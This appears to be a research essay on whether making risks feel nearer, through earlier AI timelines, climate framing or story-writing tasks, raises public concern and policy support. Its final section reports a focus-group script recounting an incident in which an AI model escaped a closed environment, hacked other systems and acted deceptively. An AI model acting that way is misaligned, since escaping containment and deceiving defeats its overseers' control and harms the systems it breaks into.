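The social result contradicted the theory, but a flaw in the questionnaire explains it. A reviewer had suggested that the abstract descriptions might sound more pleasant than the concrete ones, and ratings by other participants confirmed this. For resisting temptation, for instance, the abstract choice is "showing moral courage" and the concrete one is "saying 'no'." People chose the more pleasant descriptions for Hannah, and these were usually the abstract ones. When the researchers adjusted for pleasantness, the social effect fell to 0.006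 SD, which is effectively zero, and the effect of time rose from 0.08 to 0.12 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19.

The form does register abstract thinking. In earlier tests by the same team, participants asked directly to imagine events more abstractly differed by 1.42 SD from those asked to imagine them more concretely. But the form covers only one part of abstraction, the difference between why someone does a thing and how they do it, so an effect might show up on another measure.

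SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, makes it less likely that people think of distant events more abstractly. It describes replications of 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times the original sample. Nineteen of the original findings failed to replicate, and the average effect was below about 0.2 SD. The new studies averaged only 326 participants, so most would have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. They are better evidence that the published effects were too large than that no effects exist.

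### The reply to the replication

Defenders of the theory responded in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026). They object that many participants weren't paying attention, that some were not tested in their native language, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. They also call the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness. Their reanalysis of part of the data and their new study both show an effect of distance in time.

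Inattention doesn't seem to explain the small effect of time. When Calderon and colleagues asked participants afterwards which date they had been imagining, 21.5% of those in the time experiment got it wrong. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08 SD, although the interval then just included zero. The effects also didn't differ detectably between countries or languages, which they probably would have if bad translations had hidden a large effect.

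The complaint about weak manipulations is stronger. To check that "next year" felt further away than "tomorrow", Calderon and colleagues explained to people from the other three experiments what distance in time means, then asked them. The difference was large, at 0.98 SD, but this shows only that next year sounds further away when someone asks. A participant choosing between descriptions of tooth-brushing may have forgotten the date by the third item. Sánchez and colleagues, who made people spend a minute imagining the date, found a larger effect. On the other hand, laboratories where the check showed a bigger difference in felt distance did not find bigger effects on abstraction.

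Both sides now report some effect of time, so they mainly disagree about its size. The intervals from Sánchez and colleagues' study and the multilab study overlap between 0.10 and 0.16 SD, and the estimate adjusted for pleasantness, 0.12, falls inside that range. An effect of roughly this size is a reasonable guess, perhaps rising to 0.3 SD when people concentrate on the date. The evidence for the other three kinds of distance is much worse.

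Even the effect of time may not be an effect of distance. In *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) had people sort words using two response keys. People were faster when abstract words shared a key with words about the future and concrete words shared one with words about the present. With words about the past instead of the future, the pattern largely disappeared. The past is as distant as the future, so if distance caused the pattern, it should appear for both. Perhaps people connect the future with abstraction because nobody knows its details yet.

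Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, recommends revising the theory as evidence comes in rather than treating the replication as a simple pass or fail. This is sensible, but any revised theory would have to claim much less. The theory's supporters have described the link between distance and abstraction as a basic, universal feature of human thought. Calderon and colleagues reasonably expect such a feature to produce an effect larger than 0.08 SD in an experiment with nearly 3,000 people. They also ask how such a small change in abstraction could cause the large changes in behaviour that earlier studies reported. Either those changes have some other cause or many of them were also overestimated.

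### Abstraction and the neglect of AI risk

There now seems to be only weak support for the claim that people neglect AI risk because it is far off and therefore abstract. People seem to think only slightly more abstractly about events further in the future, and the idea that abstract thinking lowers concern was never part of the theory.

The multilab results suggest that a forecast of early AI might make people think only slightly more concretely about its risks. Moving an activity from next year to tomorrow changed how near it felt by 0.98 SD but changed how abstractly people thought about it by only 0.08 SD, about a twelfth as much. If the same ratio held for AI, a forecast that made the risk feel 0.5 SD nearer would make people's thinking roughly 0.04 SD more concrete. Calderon and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need nearly 19,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting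 an effect that small.

The ratio might be different for AI. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 22, and they were imagining chores. They know how to lock a door, so they can picture the details whether they do it tomorrow or next year. Hardly anyone can picture an AI catastrophe in detail, and moving it from 2060 to 2030 doesn't supply the details. This suggests that an earlier date would do even less to make a catastrophe concrete than it does for a chore. Both years are also further away than any date in these experiments, and people may not feel much difference between two dates that are both years away.

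AI risk may well seem abstract to most people, but a distant date is probably not the main reason. Phrases such as "loss of control" would be just as vague in a forecast for next year, and a story about an AI system shutting down a particular city's water supply is concrete whether it is set in 2030 or 2060. Asking people to think concretely changed their answers on the form far more than changing the date did. Advocates who want people to picture the danger would probably do better to describe it in detail than to argue for an earlier date.

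Nearness could still raise concern without making people's thinking more concrete. A 60-year-old may worry more about AI arriving in 2030 than in 2060 because they expect to be alive for it. To test whether nearness raises concern, climate researchers have presented the same risk as near or far and measured how concerned people were.

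## Whether making a risk feel nearer raises support for acting on it

Psychologists use the term "proximising" for presenting a risk so that it feels nearer, for example by describing floods in the reader's own region instead of on another continent. Climate change campaigners have relied on it for years. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) notes that even the Australian Psychological Society recommends it.

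A message meant to make a risk feel nearer may fail to do so, or it may succeed without making people more willing to support a policy. Researchers can't tell these failures apart if they measure only policy support, and many climate experiments never asked people how near the risk felt.

### Whether messages make a risk feel nearer

Messages often make climate change feel nearer. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) covered 51 experiments on the subject. In the most common design, people read about or watched either near or distant effects of climate change. In 23 of these experiments, researchers checked whether the messages had changed how distant climate change felt. In 13 of the 23, the messages had the intended effect on every kind of distance the researchers targeted. In seven they affected only some kinds, and in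 three they affected none.

Changing the date of a risk's effects can be enough to make the risk feel nearer. In one of the experiments that Keller and colleagues reviewed, Kim and Ahn showed students climate effects happening either now or late in the century. The near version felt closer by 0.68 SD to Americans and by 0.62 SD to South Koreans.

In 2010, Bashir and colleagues made 2020 feel nearer to some Canadian students than to others by asking them to mark it on a line that ran from the present to either 2025 or 2085. The year felt nearer to students given the longer line, where it sits close to the start. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) report in *Climate Change From a Distance* that students who felt closer to 2020 also described more environmentally friendly behaviour. This is some of the better evidence that nearness in time matters, but the effects were small and the two experiments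 had only 65 and 182 participants.

Stronger vocabulary doesn't seem to help. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) describes a survey of 5,137 Americans in which phrases such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" increased neither people's sense of urgency nor their support for climate policies. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that felt distance "inconsistently responds" in newer experiments that varied when climate change was described as happening, or to whom.

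Researchers also disagree about what should feel nearer. Some asked participants how near the particular year or flood in the message felt, while others asked about climate change in general. This matters for AI because someone can feel that 2030 is close without feeling that an AI catastrophe is close.

### Climate change already feels close

Trying to make a risk feel nearer assumes that it feels distant to begin with. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) examined 27 opinion polls and found that most people think climate change is happening now and nearby. According to UNSW, almost half of Americans already thought in 1997 that it was happening. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) cites a poll in which 76% of Americans, 82% of Europeans and 98% of Chinese respondents said they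 felt its effects in their everyday lives. The answers depend on the question, though. In a British poll, only 21% thought climate change had already affected them significantly.

Van Valkengoed and colleagues also found that people who see climate change as distant are not reliably less willing to act. In some polls, people who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves strongly supported climate policies, especially if they expected developing countries to suffer. The review covered about 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, and found little evidence that this increases action.

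People who call a risk distant may simply doubt it, which is one reason felt distance is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues surveyed 217 Australians in 2014 and found a correlation of 0.79 between feeling distant from climate change and being sceptical about it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People who felt closer chose more expensive and effective emissions policies, but felt distance no longer predicted which policy people chose once the researchers accounted for scepticism.

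The same survey measured abstract thinking with the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire from the construal level experiments. Abstract thinking was unrelated to felt distance. In a second survey of 216 people, abstract thinkers felt closer to climate change, the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. This result is weak evidence because the researchers had added environmental items, and an abstract option such as "traveling in an energy efficient way" would appeal to environmentalists however abstractly they think.

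### Climate change in Britain or worldwide

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, predicted that making climate change feel nearer would change what people base their decisions on, but would not make them more willing to act. They expected people to go by how afraid they feel when thinking about climate change nearby, and by general beliefs, such as whether they are sceptical of it, when thinking about it far away.

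In the main experiment, 330 UK residents read a text about climate change that referred to either the UK or the whole world more than 20 times. Each participant also watched one of two three-minute videos. The frightening one had dramatic music, a car swept away by a flood and dead cows on parched land. The calm one had neutral music, a parked car in water up to its lights and live sheep on dry ground. Participants then rated various risks, 11 climate policies and their own intentions to act.

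Climate change felt about 0.19 SD closer to people who read the UK text than to people who read about the whole world, a difference that could be due to chance. The UK readers also rated the risk to themselves and their area about 0.25 SD higher, which is probably not due to chance. But the two groups' support for climate policies was almost the same (3.37 and 3.36 on a five-point scale), and the UK readers' intentions to act were no stronger.

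An experiment of this size has a margin of error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it can rule out a large effect on policy support but not a small one, which may be all that such a slight change in how distant the risk feels might produce.

The frightening video is a better test of whether emotion leads to support, because people who watched it were about 0.6 SD more afraid than people who watched the calm one. Their policy support was only 0.07 SD higher, which is well within the margin of error.

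The results partly supported the predictions about fear and scepticism. In an earlier experiment with 80 students, those who felt more fear perceived a higher risk only if they had read about the UK, and those who were more sceptical perceived a lower risk only if they had read about the world. In the main experiment, fear was again more closely related to perceived risk among people who read the UK text. The same was true of intentions to act, but not of policy support.

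However, this pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed the fear participants reported, not when they compared the two videos. Perhaps participants felt more afraid because they already thought the risk was high, in which case fear was not driving their judgements. If the pattern is real, a forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon should mostly affect people who are already afraid of AI.

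### Moving the date

Brügger and colleagues varied where climate change was described as happening, whereas AI forecasts vary in when they expect something to happen. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld, 2021) reports experiments on timing with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. Stressing urgency did not make voters support bold policies, although the researchers had thought it might, according to Cell Press' *Emphasizing urgency alone won't increase support for major climate policies, study finds*. Keller and colleagues report that voters who read about effects close in time were no more supportive than voters who read about distant ones.

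Voters who already considered climate change a serious problem today supported climate policy in general more, but not measures against eating meat or driving petrol cars. They felt no more dread than those who saw it as a future problem. Voters felt more dread if they thought climate change would affect them or people near them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of a drought affects how much people donate. In 2015 they showed students in Perth a video of rainfall declining across Western Australia over 70 years. They changed only the years on the screen, so that severe drought arrived by 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student then received ten one-dollar coins and could keep them or give some to a charity that restores the local landscape. Across the whole experiment, the 319 participants gave an average of about $6.

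The date had no significant effect on donations or on willingness to make sacrifices for the environment. But it also didn't change how distant climate change felt, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of making a risk feel nearer. The manipulation may have been too weak, because every group got a message after the video saying that climate change was happening now.

Students whose video showed the drought arriving by 2014 were slightly less willing to make sacrifices than the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper describes the direction of the trend inconsistently. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students thought the end of the video showed the conditions they were already living in, which didn't seem so bad. Something similar could happen if advocates announced that dangerous AI had already arrived, because people would compare the announcement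 with their ordinary daily lives.

An earlier date can even be less persuasive than a later one. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that placed major climate impacts in New York or Singapore in 2020, 2047 or 2066. Conservatives supported climate policy most when the impacts were in New York in 2066. Wang and colleagues call the results variable and hard to explain.

### Belief changes more than policy support

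Single experiments with a few hundred people can miss small effects, so it helps to combine them. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants in total. The experiments tested many kinds of message, including ones about nearness, scientific consensus, religion and national security.

On average, messages in favour of taking climate change seriously raised belief that it is happening by 0.12 SD and concern about it by 0.08 SD, but raised policy support by only 0.01 SD. Messages designed to make climate change feel near had an average effect of 0.13 SD across all these attitudes. However, only six samples tested them, and the paper advises readers to ignore estimates based on so little data.

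Messages that cast doubt on climate change had a much larger effect, lowering people's scores by 0.29 SD. If messages about AI work the same way, one article dismissing AI as hype could undo the effect of several warnings.

Most of these experiments tested a single short message. Rode and colleagues note that small effects might build up if people hear a message repeatedly, or might fade, and that they can't tell which from their data. People see AI forecasts in the news repeatedly, so the estimate of 0.01 SD may understate the effect of years of coverage.

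### Writing a story about one's own life

The story-writing task in *The As-If Machine* was more demanding than reading a message, and some of its effects were much larger. An AI system wrote an opening based on each participant's circumstances. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a specialist appointment that was 14 months away because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the story involved a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue and people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

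| Effect of writing the story (SD) | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Both issues came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes changed far more on satellites than on science funding. The researchers think this is because fewer people had made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's views on it depended more on their political ideology.

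The results for people who knew little about each issue fit this explanation. Among people unfamiliar with science funding, writing the story shifted attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with reading the expert's story, while the shift was close to zero among people who knew more. The satellite experiment also produced larger effects among people unfamiliar with the issue, but that difference was statistically clear only in comparison with unrelated writing.

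People who are unfamiliar with an issue also have more to learn about it. Many participants discovered while writing that their card payments or navigation depended on satellites, and someone who already knew this would have less reason to change their mind. Some of the gap between the issues may also come from the policy questions, which differed between the two experiments. The first experiment asked only two, one of them about how much the participant had benefited from American science. The second asked seven, including whether the participant would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security.

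The researchers also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in attitudes came from felt closeness. This method combines how much the task raised closeness with how strongly closeness correlated with policy support. For satellites, compared with unrelated writing, they attributed 0.54 of the 0.67 SD change to closeness.

This doesn't prove that closeness changed anyone's attitude. The researchers know that the writing task raised closeness because they assigned the task randomly, but they didn't randomly assign closeness itself. Learning that card payments rely on satellites could make a person feel closer to the issue and, separately, convince them that it deserves more money. Participants also answered both sets of questions in the same sitting, so supporting the policy could have led them to call the issue relevant to their lives. The researchers calculate that a hidden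 cause would have to be fairly strong to explain the result, but they don't claim to have ruled one out.

The science funding figures are a reason for caution. Compared with unrelated writing, the task raised support by only 0.10 SD in total, although closeness was estimated to raise it by 0.33 SD. If both numbers are right, something else about the task must have lowered support by about 0.23 SD. Some participants did report becoming absorbed in their own medical problem and no longer thinking about science funding as a policy. Closeness may also matter less than estimated.

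The science funding questions measured closeness by asking whether people could imagine cuts affecting them and whether funding felt relevant to their lives. Closeness in these experiments had little to do with dates, so the results better support showing people how AI could disrupt their own job or hospital than giving them an earlier date. Participants reported their attitudes straight after the task, so the change may not have lasted.

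### Why policy support lags behind

If making a risk feel nearer doesn't raise support for action, one plausible reason is that people doubt action would work. The psychologist Ben Newell, who wrote the UNSW article, argues that campaigns should focus less on making climate change feel near and more on convincing people that they can act and that their actions will help. In Brügger and colleagues' main experiment, reading about the UK didn't make people more confident that climate measures work. This fits Newell's argument, but it doesn't show that greater confidence would have raised their support.

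This explanation probably applies even more to AI. A voter who thinks that no government can restrain AI companies, or that other countries would carry on regardless, has little reason to support a law, however near the danger feels. Shorter timelines could make this worse, because some people who come to expect AGI in 2030 may conclude that it is too late to do anything, whereas cutting emissions late still limits some warming.

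Support probably also depends on how much a policy would affect people's daily lives. In the German and American surveys, people who saw climate change as urgent were more likely to support a general policy, but not measures that would change what people eat or drive. Safety tests for AI models would not noticeably affect most voters, while a long pause in development might deprive them of products they want. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon therefore seems more likely to raise support for testing than for a pause.

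People's politics make less difference than one might expect. Rode and colleagues found that climate messages had about the same small effect on conservatives (0.07 SD), moderates (0.09) and liberals (0.09), although they had too little data to rule out political differences for particular kinds of message. Keller and colleagues describe several American experiments in which conservatives were less supportive after reading about distant effects, while people who read about near effects were mostly supportive whatever their politics.

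Americans already disagree about AI along party lines, but their views on particular AI policies are probably less settled than their views on climate policy. If the explanation in *The As-If Machine* is right, those views should be easier to change now than after several more years of political argument.

Support may also already be too high to rise much. Grist reports that large majorities of Americans favour ambitious climate proposals such as a carbon tax. But this can't explain Brügger and colleagues' result, because an average of about 3.4 out of 5 leaves room for an increase. High support may limit any increase when pollsters ask whether the government should regulate AI at all, since most American voters already say yes. Researchers would be more likely to detect an effect of timelines if they asked about specific and costly measures.

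Concern about climate change can still rise a lot. UNSW reports that the share of Australians who were very concerned about it grew from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and Newell thinks the 2019–20 bushfires were almost certainly part of the reason. The increase is roughly 0.5 SD, about six times the average effect of a message on concern in Rode and colleagues' analysis. Because people had watched their country burn, Newell doubts that describing the change as a drop in psychological distance adds anything to the explanation.

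Advocates may not always need to make a risk feel nearer to win support. In an American survey experiment by Singh, described by Keller and colleagues, people who felt close to climate change supported policies that would start now or later, while people who felt distant from it supported only those that would start later. An AI law could likewise be delayed, taking effect only when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could support that law without changing their timeline.

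## Experiments on AI forecasts and AI risk messages

Telling people that climate damage will come sooner rarely makes them more willing to act, and Menon and Zhang got a similar result when they gave Americans dates for AI. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether an early AI forecast raises concern, but it described job loss, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic AI risk. Other researchers have tested warnings of AI catastrophe, but they compared them with messages about other harms and didn't vary the date.

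### Job loss by 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, 2,440 people took part in an experiment by Menon and Zhang. Participants read a forecast that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, except for a control group, which read no forecast. According to UC Merced, the text described the rapid development of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also listed workers machines might replace, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

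Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs. They rated how confident they were in those estimates and how much they worried about job loss. They also gave their views on policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

The earlier dates generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. According to the abstract posted by UC Merced, Menon and Zhang also combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group. People who had read any forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

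Reading that experts expect AI to take jobs seems to have worried people somewhat, whichever year the forecast gave. Combining the three forecast groups also made a small effect easier to detect, because with groups of equal size it reduces the margin of error from about 0.11 SD for one forecast group to about 0.09 SD.

The UC Merced press release is less consistent than the abstract. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates. The abstract supports only the later statement. According to the release, participants also predicted automation "somewhat sooner" without meaningfully changing their views on when job losses would happen, which probably means that any shift was small.

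The date might matter more for job loss than for most harms. Someone who was 50 in 2024 will be 86 in 2060 and has little reason to fear for their own job that year, but good reason to fear for it in 2030. If even this difference didn't make people more worried, it seems less likely that moving the predicted date of a catastrophe from 2060 to 2030 would. On the other hand, most people already know what unemployment is like and have heard arguments about welfare for years, while few have settled views on AI catastrophe, so a new forecast could change more minds about catastrophe. The policies are also specific to job loss. Limits on automation are the closest to AI safety regulation, but someone could oppose them and still want the government to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

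### An effect in only one group

According to UC Merced, only the group that read the 2060 forecast was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* overstated this result by claiming that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 forecast did.

That doesn't follow. Suppose, using invented figures, that worry was 0.13 SD higher in the 2060 group than in the control group, and 0.08 SD higher in the 2026 group. With a margin of error of 0.11 SD, only the 2060 result is statistically significant. Yet the two forecast groups differ by only 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance. To show that the distant date worried people more, researchers would have to find a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups.

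The 2060 result could also be due to chance. Even if a forecast has no effect, comparing its group with the control group has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. With three forecast groups, the chance of at least one such false positive is above 10% for a single question, and Menon and Zhang asked several.

### Whether people believed the 2026 forecast

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found forecasts for 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since 2026 was less than two years away and participants could see little sign of disruption in their workplaces.

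A simple model of belief shows how an extreme forecast can backfire. A listener moves some fraction of the way from the date they expect towards the date they hear, and the fraction, or weight, depends on how credible they find the forecast:

new date = old date + weight × (forecast date − old date)

Suppose a listener expects AI to replace most workers in 2040. If they give a 2030 forecast a weight of 0.4, their estimate moves four years earlier, to 2036. If they find 2026 far-fetched and give it a weight of only 0.1, their estimate moves 1.4 years, to 2038.6. The 2026 forecast would move their estimate more than the 2030 forecast only if they gave it a weight above about 0.29 (4 divided by 14). An advocate who always quotes the earliest date an expert has given may therefore persuade fewer people than one who quotes a more moderate date.

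But the model can't explain the 2060 result. If the same listener gives a 2060 forecast a weight of 0.4, their estimate of when AI will take jobs moves eight years later, to 2048, which should make them less worried. Disbelief in the 2026 forecast would explain why it had no effect, but not why people who read the 2060 forecast worried more than people who read no forecast.

Perhaps the text changed people's minds about whether AI would take jobs, as well as when. For example, a nurse might think AI has a 20% chance of ever replacing nurses. She might find a text about 2060 sensible and raise her estimate to 35%, but dismiss all of a text about 2026 as silly. The distant date would then worry her more because it made the rest of the message believable.

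This explanation is open to doubt. According to ScienceBlog, the worry was about losing a job within the next decade, and a nurse who accepted a 2060 date would have little reason to worry about that. Chance may be the better explanation. Menon and Zhang didn't test how the credibility of the forecasts affected people, so their data can't settle the question. A later experiment could do so by giving some readers evidence for the early date and others only the date.

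Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". This is compatible with Grace and colleagues' survey, even though AI researchers in that survey put the automation of all tasks twice as far away when asked for probabilities instead of years. People may not notice how a question's wording affects the number they give for a vague expectation, but they can consider and reject a forecast that someone else makes.

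People may be especially likely to reject a forecast that rests on authority. In *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a test of different arguments for taking AI risk seriously, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. The test's author noted that advocates constantly use this argument in public. Menon and Zhang's text also relied on expert predictions. The same forecast might have persuaded more people if the text had explained why AI might replace nurses by 2030.

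### What a finding of no effect rules out

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. With about 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang had that power for a difference of about 0.16 SD between two groups. If they observed a difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.11 SD. An experiment like this can therefore rule out a moderate effect of the date on policy support, and most effects that people would call small.

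It can't rule out the effect the causal chain predicts. Suppose reading a forecast shifts the date people believe by 0.2 SD, each 1 SD shift in that date changes concern by 0.2 SD, and each 1 SD change in concern changes policy support by 0.4 SD. Policy support then changes by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016 SD. The table gives the number of people each group would need for 80% power.

| What the researchers measure | Expected effect (SD) | People needed per group |
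|---|---|---|
| Believed date | 0.2 | about 390 |
| Concern | 0.04 | about 9,800 |
| Policy support | 0.016 | about 61,000 |

Menon and Zhang's experiment had about a hundredth of the participants it would need to detect an effect of 0.016 SD on policy support. If the true effect were that size, their chance of a significant result would be about 6%, compared with 5% if the forecast had no effect.

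These slopes are guesses, and the real ones could be steeper. In *The As-If Machine*, policy attitudes on science funding moved 0.4 times as much as felt closeness, and those on satellites moved 1.4 times as much. An effect of 0.016 SD would also be too small to be of practical use to most campaigners, even if a very large experiment could detect it.

Menon and Zhang's most informative finding is that people's own estimates hardly moved, because the experiment was large enough to detect a shift of 0.2 SD in the believed date. The experiment therefore appears not to have changed beliefs enough to show whether an early date worries people who believe it.

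Researchers could answer that question at lower cost with a more persuasive text than with a larger sample. If a text shifted the believed date by 0.8 SD instead of 0.2, the expected effect on policy support would be 0.064 SD, and each group would need about 3,800 people instead of 61,000. Such a text would probably have to give reasons for the date, and researchers would need to make sure those reasons didn't raise concern independently of the date. They could give every group equally detailed reasons that differ only in the speed of progress they imply.

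### Messages about jobs that did change attitudes

Other experiments have changed people's minds about AI and jobs without giving a date. Battiston and colleagues showed some participants a pessimistic political statement that predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised policies to protect workers. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. The share who mentioned job losses when explaining their answer rose by 12.1 points.

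An increase of 6.7 points is about 0.14 SD. Menon and Zhang would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size, so chance and sample size may partly explain why the two experiments got different results. But the differences in the statement and the question are better reasons to expect different results. The pessimistic statement told people both how AI would harm workers and what politicians would do about it, so it is impossible to tell which part persuaded them. The question was also easier to agree with, because people can want politicians to do something without supporting a basic income.

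When participants chose among specific policies, the pattern was less clear. All three statements, including one that was optimistic about AI, slightly raised support for redistribution, and their small effects on support for regulation and education were also similar. If good news and bad news about AI both make people favour redistribution, worry can't be the only reason. However, support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Participants responded more to the statement that opposed their initial view of AI, as one would expect if people learn most from arguments they haven't already accepted.

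Information about a person's own occupation may work better than a general forecast. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs, and changed their training plans when researchers corrected them. In another experiment, by Golin and Rauh, learning about the potential for automation increased support for redistribution but had limited effects on intentions to retrain. However, in Zhang's 2022 experiment, *No Rage Against the Machines*, the threat of automation did not change policy preferences.

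Focus groups suggest one reason why worry about jobs often doesn't lead to support for a policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could come to expect job losses in 2030 and worry a great deal, but respond by retraining instead of supporting a new law.

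That explanation doesn't apply to catastrophic AI risk, since retraining can't protect anyone from extinction. People who worry about catastrophe have few private ways to protect themselves, so their worry might turn into support for government action more readily than worry about jobs does. It might also leave them feeling resigned.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

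Critics of AI safety campaigns argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, convincing the public to expect catastrophe soon would distract people from those harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 from the UK. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing similar across groups.

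The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Reading a few headlines can evidently make people somewhat more willing to believe in catastrophic AI risk.

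The results for present harms were mixed. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the ratings rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 for that rise, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms, which seems fair, though a small effect remains possible.

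Participants considered present harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But the question asked how likely each outcome was "within the next ten years", so someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity in 2050 should give a low answer. The low ratings for extinction may therefore partly reflect long timelines, not only doubt that AI could ever be so dangerous.

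The experiments have other limits. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through Prolific, a paid survey website, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. They measured what people think AI can do, not how much they fear it. Their capability question combined two things by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so they added separate questions on likelihood and impact in later experiments. Because the control group read nothing, some of the difference could come from reading any news about AI.

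### Jobs, children and extinction

Beliefs about extinction can shift a little, but another subject may work better for a campaign. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local politician. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

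Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction ranked last or second-last among the themes in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that distant, diffuse threats fail to mobilise people.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it measures only how messages rank against each other. There was no control group, so the test can't show that a message about jobs would make anyone sign anything, or that a message about extinction wouldn't. If messages about jobs persuaded 6% of readers to write to their representative and messages about extinction persuaded 5%, extinction could still come last in every comparison.

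The test also doesn't show that extinction messages did badly because extinction seems far off. Extinction is stranger than job loss, harder to picture and less familiar from people's own lives, and many people don't believe it will happen, so timing could be a minor part of the problem. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single poor one could pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where one message about an AI therapist accounted for most of the theme's poor result.

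The comparison is better evidence about where to start a conversation than about the effect of timelines. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about everyday harms to win rules such as safety testing and independent audits, because they think the same rules would later help against catastrophic harms. They acknowledge that this approach might win only narrow rules, such as age limits for chatbots.

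### A real incident

People may need to see that a strange danger is possible before any argument about its timing can affect them. Engagious, which tests political messages, found some support for this in two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how each group responded to a script about AI risk.

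The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a closed environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. (Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models.) Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

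Unlike a forecast, an incident does not require people to trust a company executive's judgement about the future, or to wonder whether the executive is exaggerating to make the product sound powerful. It also gives them a concrete event to picture. If the same is true more widely, news of what AI systems have already done will change more minds than another expert's timeline forecast.

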